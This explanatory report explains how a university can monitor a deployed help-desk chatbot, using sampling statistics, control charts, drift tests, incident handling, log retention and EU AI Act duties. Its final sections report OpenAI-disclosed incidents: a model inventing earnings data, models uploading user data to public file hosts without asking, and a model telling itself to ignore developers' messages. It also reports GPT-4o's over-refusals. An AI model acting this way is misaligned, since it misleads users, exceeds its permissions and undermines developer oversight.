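Automatic detectors can check every answer, but when failures are rare, most of their flags may be false alarms. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as hallucination detectors on conversations about Korean finance, half of which ended in a hallucination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 84% of the hallucinations, and 88% of its flags were correct. If its detection and false-alarm rates were the same on the university's answers, 2% of which are faulty, only about 13% of its flags would be correct.

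Detectors can also mistake the results of a good fix for failures. The commercial models in that test tended to treat any refusal as a fault, even a justified one. If the university teaches its chatbot to decline questions that the handbook doesn't answer, such a detector may report more failures than it did before the fix. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation when it identifies a potential issue. OpenAI tells developers that a flag calls for review and does not establish that anyone broke a rule.

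Incidents, such as a complaint to the press or a data breach, show that a failure can do real harm but reveal almost nothing about how often it happens. One workshop participant also objected that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

### Turning a risk-weighted sample into a rate

Staff who read only random answers will spend most of their time on good ones. A risk-weighted sample includes a larger share of the answers most likely to be wrong. OpenAI's LASER method has a similar purpose, combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth evaluating.

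To get an overall rate from such a sample, staff weight each group's failure rate by its share of traffic, as they did with the confidence levels. Suppose the university divides a month's 200,000 handbook answers into three groups and labels 1,000 of them:

| Group | Answers | Share of traffic | Labelled | Faulty | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector or a student | 6,000 | 3% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
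| About recently changed rules | 34,000 | 17% | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Everything else | 160,000 | 80% | 400 | 4 | 1% |

The raw rate is 106 out of 1,000, or 10.6%. The corrected rate is:

0.03 × 30% + 0.17 × 4% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.4%

This estimate is uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, which is only slightly better than a simple random sample of 1,000 answers would give. But staff have 106 failures to study, instead of the about 24 they would have had from a random sample.

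Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group, in which each faulty answer stands for 400 others. A single labelling mistake there moves the overall rate by 0.2 points. Skipping the group because it looks safe would be worse, since the university would then have no evidence about four fifths of its answers. If the software picks answers by a continuously changing risk score, it has to record each answer's chance of selection at the time. Each labelled answer is then weighted by one divided by that chance.

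### The Korean finance field test

Few operators publish a failure rate from a chatbot in use, but Cho and colleagues include one in their paper. An industry partner ran an internal field test of a deployed chatbot that answers financial questions from retrieved documents. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 answers and flagged 960 as errors. "Error" covered more than hallucination, including outdated reference documents, poor handling of attacks on the chatbot and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 in detail and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimated hallucination rate is:

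(960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) = 42.4% × 51.6% = 21.9%

If the inspected cases were chosen at random from the flagged ones, this figure is uncertain by about 2.3 percentage points either way. The small number of inspected cases contributes 2.0 points and the flagged share contributes about 1.05. As independent errors, these combine as √(2.0² + 1.05²) ≈ 2.3.

Cho and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 434 flagged answers they inspected, and the choice could matter far more than the 2.3 points. The rate would be 9.9% if inspectors had started with the most obvious hallucinations and none of the other 526 flagged answers contained one, and 33.1% if all 526 did.

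The calculation also assumes that none of the 1,305 unflagged answers contained a hallucination. That is unlikely, because a third of the confirmed cases were fabricated details, which an assessor can easily miss if they sound plausible. If 5% of the unflagged answers contained a hallucination, the overall rate would rise to almost 25%. If experts had read just 200 random unflagged answers and found no hallucinations, they could have capped the undercount at about 0.9 percentage points.

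For these reasons, 21.9% is probably an underestimate by the paper's own definition. But that broad definition includes 11 cases in which the chatbot wrongly refused to answer and 21 in which its answer missed the point of the question. Excluding these cases brings the definition closer to the university's and lowers the estimate to 18.8%.

### Drift

A fix can stop working when the questions, the documents or the model changes, even if nobody has changed the fix itself. For example, OpenAI suspects that public chats collected several years ago may not trigger the failures that current ones do.

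Changing models can replace one failure with another. When Cho and colleagues had two models answer the same 404 questions, GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 3. But Gemini answered 44 times when the documents didn't contain the answer, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. An operator that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini and counted only refusals would have seen a large improvement and missed the increase in unsupported answers.

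To tell the causes apart, the university can put a fixed set of a few hundred questions to the chatbot every week, once with a saved copy of the handbook and once with the current one:

| Fixed questions, saved handbook | Fixed questions, current handbook | Live sample | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Worse | Students are asking different questions |
| No change | Worse | Worse | Documents or search |
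| Worse | Worse | Worse | Model, instructions or settings |

Staff have to update the expected answers when a rule changes, or the second column will show failures that aren't real. Counting questions by topic each week gives an early warning and requires no labelling. If questions about fee waivers jump from 2% to 30% of the total, staff can check those answers before the overall rate changes.

Missing labels are a serious obstacle for many operators. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that correct answers for live traffic are often late, expensive or unavailable. The university mostly avoids this problem because it has the handbook.

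### A control chart for the help desk

Weekly failure rates go up and down by chance, and staff who react to every rise will waste their time. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows how much variation to expect. Its limits are:

centre ± 3 × √(centre × (1 − centre) / sample size)

With a centre of 2% and 500 random answers a week, the limits are 2% ± 1.9 points, or 0.1% to 3.9%. Staff therefore raise an alarm if 20 or more answers in a week are faulty. They should also investigate a week with no faulty answers, because zero is below the lower limit.

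| Week | Faulty answers out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 11 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 17 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 23 | 4.6% |

Week 5 is high but within the limits. Week 6 is an alarm.

If the true rate stays at 2%, the chart will give a false alarm for too many failures about once in six years, but it will be slow to detect real increases. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the chart has a 53% chance of an alarm in any one week, so detection will take two weeks on average. If the rate rises to 3%, the weekly chance is only 12%. The university should therefore keep a second chart that pools four weeks, with an alarm at 59 faulty answers out of 2,000. This chart has nearly a 60% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, compared with about 40% for four separate weekly checks.

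The chart's centre of 2% is an estimate from 1,500 labelled answers and could be off by 0.7 percentage points. If the true failure rate had been 2.7% from the start, the weekly chart would give a false alarm about once every four months. Staff should recalculate the centre after about ten uneventful weeks, but should not raise it just because failures have increased.

The chart works for hallucinations because they are common enough to count. A weekly sample of 500 answers will almost never include a privacy leak, so a single confirmed leak should trigger an alarm. For stereotypes, the university can run its paired-name test on a batch of live requests each month and chart the net rate.

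### After an alarm

The workshop participants were unsure what should happen once monitoring finds something. One asked who is responsible for remediating incidents, and another found it unclear what the plan is when someone detects an anomaly. The stages in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* for critical safety incidents are detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, then external reporting. A help desk can use a plainer version, with a named person in charge of each step:

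1. **Reproduce the failure.** Ask the same question with the saved configuration, many times if necessary. A failure that occurs in 5% of tries needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Failing to reproduce it doesn't prove that the student was wrong.
2. **Contain it.** Return to the previous instructions or search index, or replace answers on the affected topic with a link to the right page. An operator that rents its model may be unable to go back to the old version, because the vendor has withdrawn it.
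3. **Fix the cause.** In week 6, suppose 14 of the 23 faulty answers concern accommodation deposits, and the logs show that the search returned last year's page. Someone has uploaded an old file, and the repair is to remove it and find out how it got in.
4. **Re-test.** Compare the chatbot with and without the repair, and check for side effects.
5. **Add the case and a few variants to the permanent test set.**
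6. **Record what happened.** Note when the failure began, whom it affected, what caused it, what changed and which evidence shows that the change worked.

If the chatbot leaks private data, the university should first contain the leak, even if that means switching the chatbot off. It should also preserve the evidence, tightly restrict access to it, and search for other people affected. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an operator normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to notify the regulator.

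As with reported failures, chance can make a repair look better than it is. If the true rate of faulty answers in week 6 was 3%, staff would expect 15 rather than the 23 they found, so the count would probably fall the following week even without a repair.

Small repairs need only a short re-test. The following events call for the full one, covering all three failures:

- The vendor changes or withdraws the model, or alters a setting such as reasoning effort.
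- The university changes its instructions, filters or search method.
- The chatbot gains a new tool or collection of files.
- It gets a new audience, such as applicants, or starts answering in another language.
- The control chart gives an alarm that staff can't explain, or the fixed questions get worse.
- Someone confirms a privacy leak or another failure with serious consequences.
- A term has passed since the last full re-test.

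Practitioners disagree about whether to run checks on a fixed schedule or in response to specific events. Doing both seems sensible, because a change that nobody notices won't trigger a check.

### Keeping logs without creating another leak

All this requires records of what students asked and what the chatbot answered, and those records can themselves expose personal data. Removing names does not always prevent this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can identify a user even when the attached identifier reveals nothing. They also cite a study of public chats in which personal-data detectors mostly missed sensitive material in sexually explicit stories.

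The university can reduce the risk by redacting conversations, keeping totals where it doesn't need text, and deleting the originals quickly. A reasonable schedule might be:

| Record | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | 30 days | Two named members of staff |
| Redacted samples with their labels | One year | The chatbot team |
| Versions of the instructions, settings and handbook | As long as the chatbot runs | The chatbot team |
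| Weekly totals by topic, with groups below ten merged | As long as the chatbot runs | Anyone |

Merging small groups matters because a total can identify someone. If a weekly total shows that one philosophy student asked about suspending her studies, her tutor may know who it was.

Redaction can hide the leaks that staff are looking for. If the software masks every student number before saving a conversation, an answer that revealed a classmate's number will look the same as one that repeated the student's own. The leak check therefore has to run before redaction, comparing any number in the answer with the logged-in account and saving only the result of that comparison. Redaction can also confuse a grader. OpenAI suspected this had happened when GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate more facts than its predecessor.

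Short retention also means that a student who got a wrong deadline in March may not discover the error until May, after the university has deleted the conversation. A "report a problem" button can preserve the conversation with the student's consent, but only if the student notices the error before the deletion. Staff can at least ask the saved version of the old chatbot the same question, if the vendor still offers the model.

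If students can opt out of having their conversations reviewed, the sample no longer represents everyone. Suppose 20% opt out, mainly before asking about illness or debt, and the chatbot fails in 6% of their conversations. If it fails in 2% of the reviewed conversations, the overall failure rate is 2.8%. Staff can estimate this gap without reading anyone's conversation by testing the chatbot with realistic questions on those subjects.

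### Cost, staff and incentives

Rao and colleagues mainly report obstacles, many of them organisational. Participants mentioned the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring qualified people, and user-study approvals that took months. The number of conversations can grow faster than the number of people able to read them. Vendors can release a new version before the operator has worked out how to monitor the last one.

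Participants also complained that logs were scattered across separate systems. At the university, the vendor may hold the model's answers, the library the search records and the IT department the logins. Unless all three store the same conversation number, nobody can tell which file the chatbot showed to which student. Adding this number is easy before launch but almost impossible once the logs have been recorded without it.

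Measurement can also mislead a well-funded team. Participants raised Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, a manager who promises fewer user reports can deliver them by hiding the report button. Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get.

The workshops took place in spring 2025, and Sheahan's account suggests that models have since taken over some of the reading. But better models don't give operators a reason to publish bad news. Participants pointed to a lack of incentives for reporting incidents and noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary, so some of the pressure to monitor has to come from the law.

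### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after they go on the market. Under Article 72, providers must have a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Under Article 73, they must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the EU AI Act's main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for other high-risk systems to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

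A chatbot that helps decide whom to admit or marks students' work is probably high-risk, while one that only explains the handbook probably isn't. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, subject to data protection law, so keeping logs for only 30 days would usually not be enough for a high-risk chatbot.

Data protection law already applies to ordinary chatbots, and it requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT had falsely responded that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, but the response included his real home town and the correct number of children.

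By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people and no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. In an earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI had offered to block the data but said it could not correct it. For the person concerned, a block or a web search may be enough, as long as it keeps working. To verify such a fix, an operator should ask about the person in many different ways, with search on and off, and repeat the test after every model change.

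### Voluntary disclosure

Some failures don't clearly fit existing reporting rules. In 2026, OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the incident fitted neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

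On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. The process is voluntary. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve third parties, take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

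The first six reports contain useful detail and some embarrassing facts. In one, a model failed to find earnings data and made some up. In another, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written instructions to itself, such as to ignore developers' messages.

The framework covers misalignment, so an ordinary error such as a wrong deadline would not qualify. Its larger limitation is that OpenAI decides what counts as a case, investigates it and chooses what to publish. Fried and Sabin date some of the uploads to October and January, many months before the announcement. A deadline of six business days shortens such delays only if it runs from when somebody first notices the behaviour.

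Self-selected reports also can't show whether a failure is becoming rarer. Ten reports next year could mean that the models behave worse, that OpenAI has improved its detection or that employees have become more willing to report failures. OpenAI could make the trend easier to judge by publishing how many conversations or tasks it searched for each kind of failure. The university could likewise publish how many answers it labelled in its weekly random sample and how many it found faulty, including in the bad weeks.
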